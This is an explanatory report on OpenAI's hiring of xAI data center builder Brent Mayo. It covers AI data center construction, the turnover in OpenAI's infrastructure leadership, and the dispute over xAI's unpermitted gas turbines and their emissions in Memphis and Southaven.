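# OpenAI's hiring of Brent Mayo from xAI

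## The hire, the two companies and how an AI data center is built

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had hired Brent Mayo, who had led data center construction for Elon Musk's AI company xAI. By late August Mayo headed data center "build and delivery" at OpenAI, as Oladimeji reported in *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (2026). Build and delivery means constructing, powering and testing a data center, then handing it over for use.

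Mayo came to this work from the oil industry. A profile in The Information, published while Mayo was at xAI, described a career that went from oil rigs in Dubai and South Korea to the supercomputers xAI was building in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI calls its group of data centers in and around that city Colossus.

### OpenAI and xAI

The two companies share a founder, Musk, who helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI Hires Away Tesla and xAI Talent Amid Fierce AI Engineering Race*. According to Beltran (2025), Musk publicly disowned OpenAI in February 2023 after Microsoft invested billions more dollars in it, and that July he launched xAI as an alternative, with a first team that included engineers from Microsoft and Google. Musk has also sued OpenAI. xAI's chatbot Grok now competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and xAI's coding and agents project, Macrohard,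 competes with OpenAI's Codex.

xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Its business now goes by the name SpaceXAI. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported two accounts of the SpaceX merger. Musk presented it as a step towards satellites that would run AI models in orbit. Skeptics noted that it also gave xAI a way to pay for chips, electricity and buildings on the ground, which it needed in very large amounts.

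OpenAI had the same need. Fortune (2025) described the company as moving from building models to building the systems that run them, with its president, Greg Brockman, in charge. The main programme for this is Stargate, which OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The partners committed $500 billion to 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies state the size of their largest data centers in gigawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run.

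### Why a data center builder is sought after

Developers train and run most large AI models on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. The biggest sites hold hundreds of thousands of them. Colossus had reached around 200,000 by early 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* (2026), and the local utilities planned to supply the campus with 300 megawatts. If that figure covered the whole site, it would come to about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and networking, which is roughly the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so cooling capacity has to grow with the power supply.

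The chips are also where most of the money goes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centers, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and everything else, from land to electrical equipment and construction labor, for $14 billion. (At that rate Stargate's 10 gigawatts would cost about $440 billion, not far from the announced sum.)

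Those proportions explain why delay is so expensive. If we assume, only for a sense of scale, that the hardware has a useful life of five years, a gigawatt's worth loses about $500 million in value every month, whether or not it is being used. A company that has its GPUs but is still waiting for a substation takes that loss without getting any training runs or revenue. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* also points out that when a site cannot get electricity on schedule, it strands capital the company has already committed.

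So a person who can get a site running a few months early may be worth far more than their salary, at least if the speed really comes from them. xAI had a reputation for such speed. Gardizy, in *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals*, described a propeller plane repeatedly flying over the Memphis building while its passengers took photographs, and reported that the project had set off a race among OpenAI and others to build bigger. OpenAI's ambitions have grown since Stargate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, a remark that Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* takes as its starting point. Stargate's original schedule averages 2.5 gigawatts a year, so Altman's goal is about twenty times as fast.

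### The steps of a build

A developer starts by finding a site and getting permission to use it. The site needs space, a strong electricity supply and usually water. The permits cover land use, construction and, where generators will run, air pollution. xAI shortened this stage in Memphis by taking over a vacant Electrolux appliance factory, and it also chose an existing building for its next campus, in Southaven, Mississippi. Disputes over permits can continue long after the computers are running. In Memphis, environmental and civil-rights groups challenged xAI's gas generators under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

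Electricity comes next, though in practice the developer has to pursue it from the first day. A grid connection requires the utility's approval and often new substations, which lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Data Center Frontier describes the sequence in Memphis. The city's utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, first approved 150 megawatts for Colossus, part of it through an existing substation and part through a new one. The second 150 megawatts required another new substation and further upgrades. xAI also had to let the utility reduce its supply when the grid was under stress.

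The alternative is on-site generation, which mostly means gas turbines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers prefer gas because it is relatively cheap, it can supply power around the clock, and gas plants can be built fairly quickly. xAI used turbines to supply power while the grid work was under way. OpenAI's Stargate also uses gas, and Epoch AI expects it to connect more later to the Texas grid, which has abundant wind power.

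A power plant looks inexpensive compared with the chips. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that a gas plant large enough for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $3.5 billion. At the rough figure of $500 million a month for idle hardware, the plant would recover its construction cost, excluding fuel, by bringing the site into service seven months sooner. It might well be worth building even at twice the price. This is why companies put up with the permit fights and local opposition that turbines bring.

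Meanwhile the developer must order the equipment that takes longest to arrive. This includes transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power and cut it off when something fails. Manufacturers have long waiting lists for both. Giga Energy, which makes such equipment, writes that three years is not uncommon for very large projects, and attributes this to traditional vendors' difficulty in procuring these items. Giga sells a faster alternative and has an incentive to make the ordinary route look slow, so three years is probably a bad case rather than the norm.

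To construct the building, crews pour a foundation, put up steel, run conduit and wire, and install the mechanical systems. Giga Energy says the work takes 18 months or more when done in that order, with testing at the end. Builders have been getting faster. SynMax, which sells data from satellite images, finds that the median build now takes five months less than older planning models assume, and that very large campuses often finish sooner than midsize ones. It credits factory-built power units, pre-cast concrete and temporary power supplies.

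Builders install the cooling at the same time. In a dense AI data center, pipes carry liquid to each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, and pumping units circulate the liquid and transfer its heat to a larger water loop. xAI made the liquid-cooled rack its standard building block so that it could repeat one design across a hall. The system also needs a water supply, and in Memphis xAI proposed paying for a plant that would supply up to 13 million gallons of treated wastewater a day, reducing the draw on local aquifers.

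Then technicians install the servers and connect them to power, coolant and the network. The network matters more than in an ordinary data center because in a large training run, thousands of GPUs work on the same model and constantly exchange results. A single slow or faulty link can hold up all the GPUs.

The last stage is commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before the data center enters service. They typically run the electrical system at full load using banks of heaters in place of servers, cut the incoming supply to check that the backup takes over, and look for leaks and hot spots before using the building to run billions of dollars' worth of chips. Faults found at this stage are costly because almost all the money has been spent and the data center hasn't earned any revenue yet.

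Power usually takes longest. Data Center Frontier concluded that electricity, not chips, cooling or networking, slowed xAI in Memphis. Across the United States, projects can wait years for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land to operation, but a count that starts at the building site leaves out any time the developer spent beforehand on power, permits and transformer orders. Some of the fastest projects also avoided waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity. Much of a builder's skill therefore lies in running the steps in parallel, so that the power, the cooled hall and the servers are ready at about the same time.

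### Three ways to get capacity

An AI company can own the data center project, lease a finished building or rent servers that another company runs. Who pays for delays depends on which option it chooses.

In a self-build, the AI company controls the whole project, starting with the land, and pays for it with its own funds or loans. It also bears the consequences of delays to both the building and the chips. OpenAI's $30 billion site in Georgia comes closest to this model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive* that it is the first site OpenAI designed and led itself.

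Under a whole-facility lease, a developer finances and owns the building, and the AI company rents all of it. The developer carries the construction risk, and rent usually starts when the building is ready. But if the tenant has bought its own GPUs and the building is late, the chips sit in storage and lose value. Developers also want assurance that a tenant will pay for many years. Constantin cites an Axios report, based on a securities filing, that the chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments for their 8-gigawatt project in Ohio with the developer SB Energy.

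With cloud rental, the provider owns the servers, and sometimes the building too, and charges customers to use the servers. If chips sit idle, the provider loses money, but the customer loses time, which may hurt just as much in a race between AI companies. The customer also pays a margin for the convenience. OpenAI rents cloud capacity too. Sachin Katti, who ran its infrastructure until the autumn of 2026, named Microsoft, Google, Amazon's AWS and the cloud company CoreWeave among its partners in a farewell post that Kumar quoted in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”* (2026).

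The mix of self-built and leased sites affects Mayo's job. When OpenAI builds a data center itself, build and delivery means directing contractors and solving problems on site. When it leases one, the developer does most of that, and OpenAI's staff specify what they want, check progress and accept the finished building. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was reviving plans to lease entire facilities, which would shift some of the work to developers.

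### Timeline

Mayo joined OpenAI while the leadership of its computing organization was changing. Three leaders of the Stargate effort had left for Meta in the spring, as Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported, and the head of data centers also left OpenAI within weeks of the news about Mayo. By October the whole computing organization had a new chief, Uday Ruddarraju, also from xAI.

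| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | xAI opens the first Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis | Data Center Frontier |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces Stargate, a plan for 10 gigawatts over four years | TechRadar |
| July 2025 | Ruddarraju, head of infrastructure engineering at xAI, moves to OpenAI | Kumar |
| February 2026 | xAI becomes part of SpaceX | Nolan |
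| March 2026 | OpenAI splits its computing and infrastructure work among three teams | Oladimeji |
| April 2026 | Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan leave OpenAI's Stargate effort for Meta | Bloomberg |
| July 2026 | News of Mayo's hiring appears; Ruddarraju becomes OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute | The Wall Street Journal; Constantin |
| August 2026 | OpenAI confirms that Chris Malone, its head of data centers, has left | The Next Web |
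| October 2026 | OpenAI names Ruddarraju to replace Katti as infrastructure chief | Constantin |

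## What news reports and company statements say about the hire

The Journal first reported the hire in July, but most of the detail comes from later articles. On August 26, 2026, Oladimeji described Mayo as head of data center build and delivery. TechRadar reported the same responsibility on September 1, as did *OpenAI再度挖角SpaceX AI领域核心销售负责人*, a short item published by the Chinese technology news site TMTPost on October 17.

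The first two of these articles are mainly about the departure of Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, and the third is mainly about a sales chief who moved from xAI to OpenAI. Each gives Mayo a sentence at most, with no source for it and no comment from OpenAI, SpaceX or Mayo. All three may well rely on the Journal's reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. Still, the claim is probably right, because it is simple, OpenAI's spokespeople were answering questions about this team in August, and no report contradicts it.

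### His title at xAI and the missing details

Accounts of Mayo's rank at xAI differ. Oladimeji called him a former xAI executive, while TMTPost called him a former senior manager for data center construction and infrastructure. At a large American company, a senior manager would rank well below an executive, usually under the directors and vice presidents. "Senior manager" is the better guess because it looks like a formal title, and journalists use "executive" freely.

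The title may be a poor guide to his standing, though, and his work in Memphis is better evidence. In its profile of Mayo, The Information called Musk "his boss" and described Mayo appearing with the mayor of Memphis to pass on Musk's displeasure to local politicians and environmental activists. "Boss" might mean only that Musk controlled the company, but companies don't normally send a middle manager to deliver that kind of message. A company as young as xAI also may not have updated its titles as people's responsibilities changed.

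The later coverage also doesn't give the day he left xAI or the day he started at OpenAI, so it is unclear whether he went straight from one to the other. TMTPost describes xAI as part of SpaceX. That was true in October, but it doesn't establish whether Mayo was still at xAI when SpaceX took it over in February. His departure date matters because someone who left in June would know far more about xAI's current construction plans and suppliers than someone who left in January.

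His pay, the terms of his contract and any promises he may have made to xAI about what he can do or disclose are not public. The coverage doesn't include his reasons for moving or the name of the person who recruited him. Ruddarraju, who had come from xAI a year earlier, is an obvious candidate, but that is only a guess from the order of events.

### OpenAI's infrastructure group before the reorganization

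The group Mayo joined had changed considerably in the preceding months. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, led the build-out. Goldman's *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025) called Brockman the company's "builder-in-chief" and described a round of television interviews that October with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, to announce a partnership worth tens of billions of dollars. Malone ran the data centers and reported to Brockman.

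Malone had a conventional background for the work. According to Oladimeji, he spent almost 12 years at Google on data center infrastructure and computer hardware, then nearly five at Meta as a distinguished engineer, a very senior technical rank. Keith Heyde, who worked alongside him at OpenAI, also came from Meta. DCD, a data center trade publication, reported that Heyde joined OpenAI in November 2024 after coordinating the supply chain for Meta's first cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Both came from companies that had been building data centers for many years, while Mayo had trained on oil rigs and then at a startup.

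Sachin Katti joined OpenAI in November 2025 to lead what the company calls industrial compute. He had been chief technology and AI officer at the chipmaker Intel, but had spent much of his career in universities. Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) noted that he liked to say he had never had a real job before Intel. When the article appeared in March, Katti shared responsibility for an expansion that Altman expected to cost trillions of dollars. Neither he nor Brockman specialized in construction, so both needed people below them who could get buildings finished.

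### The March split and the spring departures

That same month OpenAI reorganized the group. The Information, citing two unnamed people familiar with the changes, reported that the company had decided to rent more AI servers from major cloud providers instead of building its own data centers, and had appointed new leaders for Stargate. It now had three groups, one for the technical design of the data centers OpenAI uses, one for dealing with partners such as cloud providers and chip companies, and one for managing facilities on the ground.

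Oladimeji (2026) repeated this on March 18 in *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset*, crediting The Information, and wrote that Katti was now overseeing the Stargate groups. Oladimeji's August article stated the split as fact, without attribution. Both articles rely on The Information's report, which rests on two unnamed people, so the three count as one source. OpenAI has since confirmed that it reorganized its infrastructure staff, but not the details.

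None of the three groups The Information described focused mainly on construction, which makes sense for a company that plans to rent. It is therefore unclear how Mayo's post originated. One of the groups, perhaps the one that managed facilities, may already have handled construction, or OpenAI may have added the post after March, when its plans changed again. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because by August the company was planning a large site of its own in Georgia and was again interested in leasing whole facilities.

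The departures began soon after the split. On April 9 The Information reported that three senior people who had helped launch Stargate were leaving. Peter Hoeschele, who had played a key part in starting the programme, had already left. Shamez Hemani, who worked on business development and planning for computing capacity, and Anuj Saharan, a senior member of the computing group, had told colleagues they would leave too. The next day Bloomberg reported that all three were joining Meta. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, but they did their own reporting and named the same three people.

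A later account by Constantin, written in October, also has Hoeschele leaving for Meta with two colleagues, but names them as Heyde and Hemani, citing DCD. Oladimeji reports that Heyde left OpenAI in 2026, around the same time as Hoeschele, but names no destination. Someone most likely merged a list of people who had left OpenAI with a list of those who had gone to Meta, which would have been an easy mistake because Heyde had worked at Meta earlier. Bloomberg and The Information reported events as they happened, so Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan are the safer list. Heyde may also have returned to Meta, but the evidence for that is thin.

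Outlook Business' *The Stargate Shift* (2026) reported that Meta could spend up to $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, while OpenAI had paused its British Stargate project and, with Oracle, dropped an expansion in Texas. The three may have left OpenAI for Meta because OpenAI was building less, but none of these reports quotes them on their reasons, and a good offer from Meta would explain the move just as well.

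OpenAI's response to losing Hoeschele is more relevant to Mayo. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses* cites reports that the company did not plan to fill the post directly and might divide some of the work among its existing leaders. OpenAI pointed to Katti's appointment as evidence that the group had a leader. It handled Malone's job in much the same way a few months later, but one of the people who took on part of it was new to the company.

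### Malone's exit and the division of his job

In July, the same month as the news about Mayo, Ruddarraju became chief technology officer for compute, and Katti took on a project called GPT-Infra, which uses OpenAI's models for work such as designing semiconductors. No announcement links these changes, and it is unclear whether they were a single reorganization.

Malone's departure became public on August 24, when Anissa Gardizy reported it in the Journal. Faridi (2026), in *OpenAI Data Center Chief Departs Amid Latest Leadership Shake-Up*, noted that the Journal relied on anonymous sources and that CNBC and others later confirmed the exit. The Next Web reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to Bloomberg on the day the Journal's story appeared. Malone had been at OpenAI for 17 months, since March 2025, though some articles round this up to 18.

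OpenAI did not give a reason. In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Outlook Business, OpenAI said it had reorganized its infrastructure staff earlier in the year "to support the scale and pace of our work". TechRadar quotes a version given to the news site TechCrunch that calls the reorganization "recent", and adds that OpenAI said it still had an experienced data center team with clear leadership. Either wording could refer to March, July or both. Brockman told the Journal that because of the attention on OpenAI, "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". As quoted, none of these statements mentions Mayo.

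Malone's position had weakened before the departure. TechRadar, citing the Journal, reports that Malone had stopped reporting to Brockman and begun reporting to Katti, a vice president, which put Malone one step further from the top of the company. TechRadar suggests that this happened some weeks before the exit, but it could have been earlier, since Katti had been overseeing the Stargate groups since March. Because of this change, and because OpenAI had hired Mayo before the departure became public, it is hard to describe Mayo simply as Malone's replacement.

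According to TechRadar, three people now share the work: Ruddarraju leads the data center team, Mayo runs the build-and-delivery program and Spas Lazarov leads data center engineering. Descriptions of Lazarov's background also vary, though they could both be true. Oladimeji calls him a former Apple director, while TechRadar says he came from the data center and energy industries.

TechRadar also counts a fourth person, a chief technology officer for computing capacity whom OpenAI had declined to name. This was Ruddarraju, whom TechRadar had already counted. Constantin presented Ruddarraju's identification as new in October, but Oladimeji had published it in August, two days after the news about Malone broke.

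Gardizy's byline is also on The Information's reports from March and April, so much of what the public knows about changes inside this group comes from one reporter's contacts. The reporting has held up where others could check it. Bloomberg's own sources gave the same three names in April, and OpenAI confirmed Malone's exit within hours.

The Next Web argued that the August news showed OpenAI prefers leasing to building, because the company was reviving leasing while its head of construction was leaving. On this view, leasing is procurement and leaves a builder with less to do. But the article doesn't mention Mayo, and his hiring fits poorly with the argument. OpenAI had just hired him, a person known for construction, to run build and delivery.

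The August plan to lease buildings looks like a retreat from construction compared with the launch of Stargate in January 2025, but it was a return towards building compared with the plan The Information described in March. The March plan was to rent servers from cloud companies, which leaves the customer with almost nothing to build. The tenant of an entire facility has more to do, from overseeing the developer to getting the computers running, so a head of build and delivery fits the August plan well. The Next Web and TechRadar both report that other people took over the leasing effort from Malone, but neither says whether Mayo is one of them.

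The Next Web is more convincing on what OpenAI loses through the turnover. It argued that a data center programme depends on relationships with utilities, planning authorities, construction firms and grid operators, and that individuals hold those relationships. If so, OpenAI lost some of them in the spring and more in August. Mayo's known dealings with utilities and officials were in the Memphis area, where OpenAI has announced no major site, so he would have had to form many new local contacts. The article also noted that OpenAI had advertised in August for a power trading lead to manage its buying and selling of electricity, and concluded that running data centers for an AI company had become largely a matter of power. Mayo's experience may help more with this, because power was also xAI's main difficulty in Memphis.

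Mayo's hire was not an appointment to OpenAI's top leadership, though headlines about executives moving between rival companies can give that impression. Malone's job as head of data centers was not one of the company's top executive posts, and Mayo has one part of it. TechRadar notes that Malone was among the least senior people, by title, on the lists of OpenAI's departing leaders in 2026. Business Insider had counted 13 by August 21, before the news about Malone. The job's rank doesn't make it unimportant, since someone has to get a project as large as the Georgia site built.

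### Mayo's place in the group since October

On October 14 Bloomberg reported that Ruddarraju would take over all of OpenAI's compute and infrastructure work from Katti. This is the best-sourced of these changes, because Ruddarraju spoke about it on the record. According to Constantin's account of the interview, Ruddarraju praised Katti's handling of the commercial partnerships, expected a smooth handover and said he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side himself. Katti was to leave within weeks but stay on as an adviser. GPT-Infra went to Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip work.

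The table shows how the responsibilities moved. Its August column follows TechRadar and Oladimeji, and its October column follows Constantin and TMTPost.

| Responsibility | October 2025 | Late August 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a whole | Greg Brockman | Sachin Katti | Uday Ruddarraju |
| Data center team | Chris Malone, reporting to Brockman | Uday Ruddarraju | Uday Ruddarraju |
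| Build and delivery | Part of Malone's job | Brent Mayo | Brent Mayo |
| Data center engineering | Part of Malone's job | Spas Lazarov | No change reported |

None of the reports names Mayo's manager. In August it was most likely Ruddarraju, who led the data center team, although Mayo could have reported to Katti directly. Since October, Ruddarraju has run the whole organization, so Mayo works under him directly or indirectly. Ruddarraju and Mayo, the two people most responsible for finishing OpenAI's data centers, both learned much of the job at xAI. A year earlier, the equivalent pair were Brockman, from OpenAI's founding team, and Malone, who had come from Google and Meta.

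Mayo seems to have kept his role after the October change. Constantin reported that the business leaders under Katti would keep their jobs, and three days later TMTPost still described Mayo as in charge of data center construction and delivery. The TMTPost item is the most recent public mention of his role. If Ruddarraju spends more time with OpenAI's commercial partners, as he told Bloomberg he would have to, Mayo and Lazarov will probably take on more of the daily construction work.

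## What public records and local reporting show about his work in Memphis

Far more is public about Mayo's work at xAI than about his job at OpenAI, because xAI needed permission from utilities and regulators, and Mayo often asked for it. He was fairly new to data centers at the time. The Information reported that he had gone from oil rigs to supercomputers within "the past few years", but by December 2024 the local press was calling him xAI's top executive in Memphis.

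State and Senate records give Mayo different titles for July 2025. Whitlock (2025), an official at Mississippi's environmental regulator, addressed him as "Vice President of Operations" in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Letter to EPA re xAI* gives his title as senior manager for infrastructure, and some news coverage also calls him a "senior manager". Whitlock was answering an email from Mayo and probably copied the title from it, so vice president is the better guess for his last year at xAI. A promotion that summer would explain both titles.

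### One million chips

On December 4, 2024, Mayo said xAI could expand its Memphis data center to as many as one million Nvidia chips. Surrett and Hardiman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI poised to invest billions of dollars in Memphis supercomputer* that the expansion could bring tens of billions of dollars in further investment. The Greater Memphis Chamber went further than Mayo the same day, announcing a minimum of one million chips, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned digest of permits and court filings. The digest gets at least one interval between dates wrong, so it is most useful for the documents it quotes.

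xAI had nowhere near enough electricity for a million chips. The digest puts the need at 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts, and four weeks earlier the Tennessee Valley Authority had approved 150. Doug McGowen, who runs the city's utility, told the city council in January 2025 that the limit on supply was "a physics problem, not a political problem".

xAI kept the goal but spread it over more buildings. In March 2025 it acquired a second Memphis site, in the Whitehaven neighborhood, which became Colossus 2. At the end of that year it bought a third building, just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Wayt, in *Elon Musk’s xAI Buys Building for Third Supersized Data Center*, reported that xAI was still pursuing one million chips. Musk wrote on X that the third building would take the company's computing to almost 2 gigawatts.

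### The City Hall meeting and the wastewater plant

Mayo told politicians and activists of Musk's displeasure at a City Hall meeting in February 2025, with the mayor, Paul Young, on Mayo's side. Two people at the meeting told The Information that Mayo gave a speech full of expletives and said that, because of the local opposition, Musk now wanted to drop the wastewater recycling plant xAI had planned for cooling Colossus.

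If this was a threat, it targeted the recycling plant, one part of the project that environmentalists wanted. Colossus was drawing drinking water from the Memphis Sand aquifer, about 1.3 million gallons a day according to the local group Protect Our Aquifer. Both witnesses are unnamed and may have opposed xAI, but their account is specific and fits later events.

xAI did go ahead at first. It broke ground on an $80 million plant in August 2025, according to the digest, but Musk later said the project was on hold until Colossus 2 was complete. Young and McGowen then wrote public letters urging xAI to finish it. Musk seems to have made the decision both times, with Mayo as the messenger in February.

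### The plan for Southaven

By July 2025 xAI was interested in a former gas plant in Southaven. Hardiman reported on July 15, 2025, that Mayo had told a group of Memphians everything was "still on the table" there (*XAI exec addresses jobs, controversy, skepticism and Elon Musk*).

The plans were probably further along than that. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech acquired the property the same month. The company also met the state regulator that summer about a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant, and its permit application is dated July 2025. These details come from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter setting out the civil rights organization's case before going to court.

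On July 25 Mayo emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about "our plans to build energy resources at our property in DeSoto County". He wrote that xAI would need a permit for the permanent plant, but in the meantime it would bring in portable gas turbines, which it believed the rules allowed. Four days later Whitlock, who heads the department's air division, agreed that the turbines were exempt, provided that each stayed on a trailer and xAI intended to keep it on site for less than 12 months. He also "implore[d]" xAI to minimize emissions because of the county's existing air quality. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

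According to the NAACP, Mayo's email didn't give the number, model or likely emissions of the turbines. Whitlock also mentions a meeting, so he may have learned more there. His letter sets no limit on how many turbines xAI could install.

In another remark that July, Mayo said xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at the first Colossus site. The NAACP's lawyers took this as a sign that xAI would again run turbines without permits, and the Senate committee's letter treats it as a declared plan to do the same in Mississippi. But according to the headline of the original newspaper article, which the lawyers cite in a footnote, the xAI official did not explain how the new site would get its power. Mayo may have been talking about the building or the cooling, although xAI did later power the new site in much the same way as the first.

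### Why xAI used turbines, and how many

xAI turned to turbines in Southaven for the same reason as at the first Memphis site, where the existing substation could supply only 50 megawatts by August 2024. The grid was again too slow, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centers can generate $10 million to $12 million in revenue a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts of turbines in Southaven at the start of 2026 could support $5 billion to $6 billion a year.

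The maximum fine under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. xAI had a strong financial reason to install the turbines first and argue about them later, even though a court could find many violations and the company may earn less per megawatt than Cleanview estimates. A court order to switch the turbines off would cost xAI far more than a fine.

Opponents counted the turbines from satellite images and aircraft. On October 31, 2025, a photographer flying over Southaven recorded 18, and a thermal camera showed that at least nine were running. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) included more thermal images, published in February. Thermal images give only a minimum count of the turbines running at one moment, and turbines that are off then may run at other times.

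The turbine counts are well supported. xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, told the regulator to expect 18 turbines in September 2025 and 27 by late December, and aerial photographs match both figures. Later numbers come mainly from the regulator. Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reports the regulator's statement that xAI had added 19 turbines between March 25 and May 2, 2026, and had reported them only that week. The regulator also said xAI didn't have to report new turbines. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) drew on the regulator's emails in July. Total capacity peaked that month at about 1,775 megawatts, and The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* describes the first reduction.

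| Date | Site | Turbines without an air permit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Memphis | 16 | *xAI Colossus Memphis* |
| Early 2025 | Memphis | About 35 | *xAI Colossus Memphis* |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | NAACP |
| February 2026 | Southaven | 27 | NAACP |
| Early May 2026 | Southaven | 46 | Canary Media |
| Mid-July 2026 | Southaven | 59 | Stanciuc |
| Late July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | Gaffney |
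| August 2026 | Southaven | 58 | The Daily Memphian |

Regulators have permitted 15 turbines in Memphis and 41 in Southaven. The Southaven permit is for the permanent plant, so it covers none of the 69 temporary units.

### The argument over "temporary" turbines

Mississippi requires a permit before anyone builds a stationary source of air pollution, but it exempts 15 categories, including "mobile sources". Whitlock cited the list of exemptions in his letter to Mayo.

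The NAACP answered in its *Complaint* (2026) that the list has no exemption for temporary equipment. It also argued that "mobile sources" means cars, trains, construction machines and other things that pollute while they move. Federal emission standards cover gas turbines above a certain size, and every turbine in Southaven exceeds it. Under those standards, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle so that its owner can move it later. The NAACP added that xAI had poured concrete pads, installed at least ten transformers and put up exhaust stacks as high as a three-story building, which suggested that the company meant to stay.

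The health department of Shelby County, which includes Memphis, used a slightly different label for temporary turbines. It called them "nonroad engines", a class that includes portable equipment. But the federal definition excludes any engine subject to the standards for stationary sources, so the argument has the same problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized a new turbine rule in January 2026. According to the digest, the rule treats turbines in long-term roles at one site as stationary even when they are portable, though the meaning of "long-term" is open to some dispute.

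Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI is likely to prevail in NAACP data center lawsuit* (2026) takes the opposing view, describing the turbines as mobile, modular units that supply power until a grid connection is ready and arguing that ordinary power plant rules were not meant for them. That description is fair for xAI's use of turbines at the first Memphis site. It fits Southaven less well, because xAI planned to follow the temporary turbines there with a permanent gas plant on the same land. The federal definition also depends on whether a turbine moves while it operates, not on how long its owner plans to keep it.

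xAI's better argument is about fairness. It asked the regulator before it installed anything and received a written answer. On October 30, 2026, the federal judge in the case, Debra Brown, agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported. But Brown held that the regulator's view did not bind the court, and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The regulator's letter may still help xAI when the court considers penalties.

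### The pollution

The main concern is nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the airways and help form ozone, a major part of smog. The turbines also emit carbon monoxide, fine particles that can damage the lungs and heart, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. A plant counts as a major source of nitrogen oxides at 250 tons a year, so this one would qualify even if the estimate were six times too high. The threshold for formaldehyde is 10 tons, just over half the estimate.

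The lawyers calculated these figures rather than measuring emissions. They combined emission rates from xAI's consultant with manufacturers' specifications, and used the EPA's standard factors for formaldehyde. Such estimates normally assume that every turbine runs at full capacity all year, so actual emissions were probably lower. But in February 2026 the lawyers noted that no public information confirmed the consultant's rates, and some turbines were older models that may pollute more than their specifications indicate.

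Emissions depend heavily on the equipment on each turbine. The 14 smaller units in Southaven had selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust. According to xAI's figures, their exhaust contained 2 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, compared with 25 for most of the larger turbines, which used water injection. Shelby County's permit for 15 of the same smaller model allows about 87 tons a year in total. If the 14 in Southaven performed as well, they would emit roughly 80 of the 1,700 tons, and the other 13 turbines would emit almost all the rest. Waiting to run those 13 until they had better controls would therefore have prevented most of the emissions, but xAI would have gone without more than 300 megawatts in the meantime.

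Emissions estimates rose as xAI added turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

Public monitors around Memphis record high ozone levels. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents the NAACP in these disputes, told the EPA that four of the area's five monitoring sites violated the federal standard, up from none three years earlier. But according to the NAACP's own complaint, high-ozone days in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have been increasing since 2019, well before xAI arrived. Traffic and other industry also contribute to ozone, and wind carries it between areas. The readings are good evidence that the region had little room for a new source of pollution, but they don't show how much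 xAI added.

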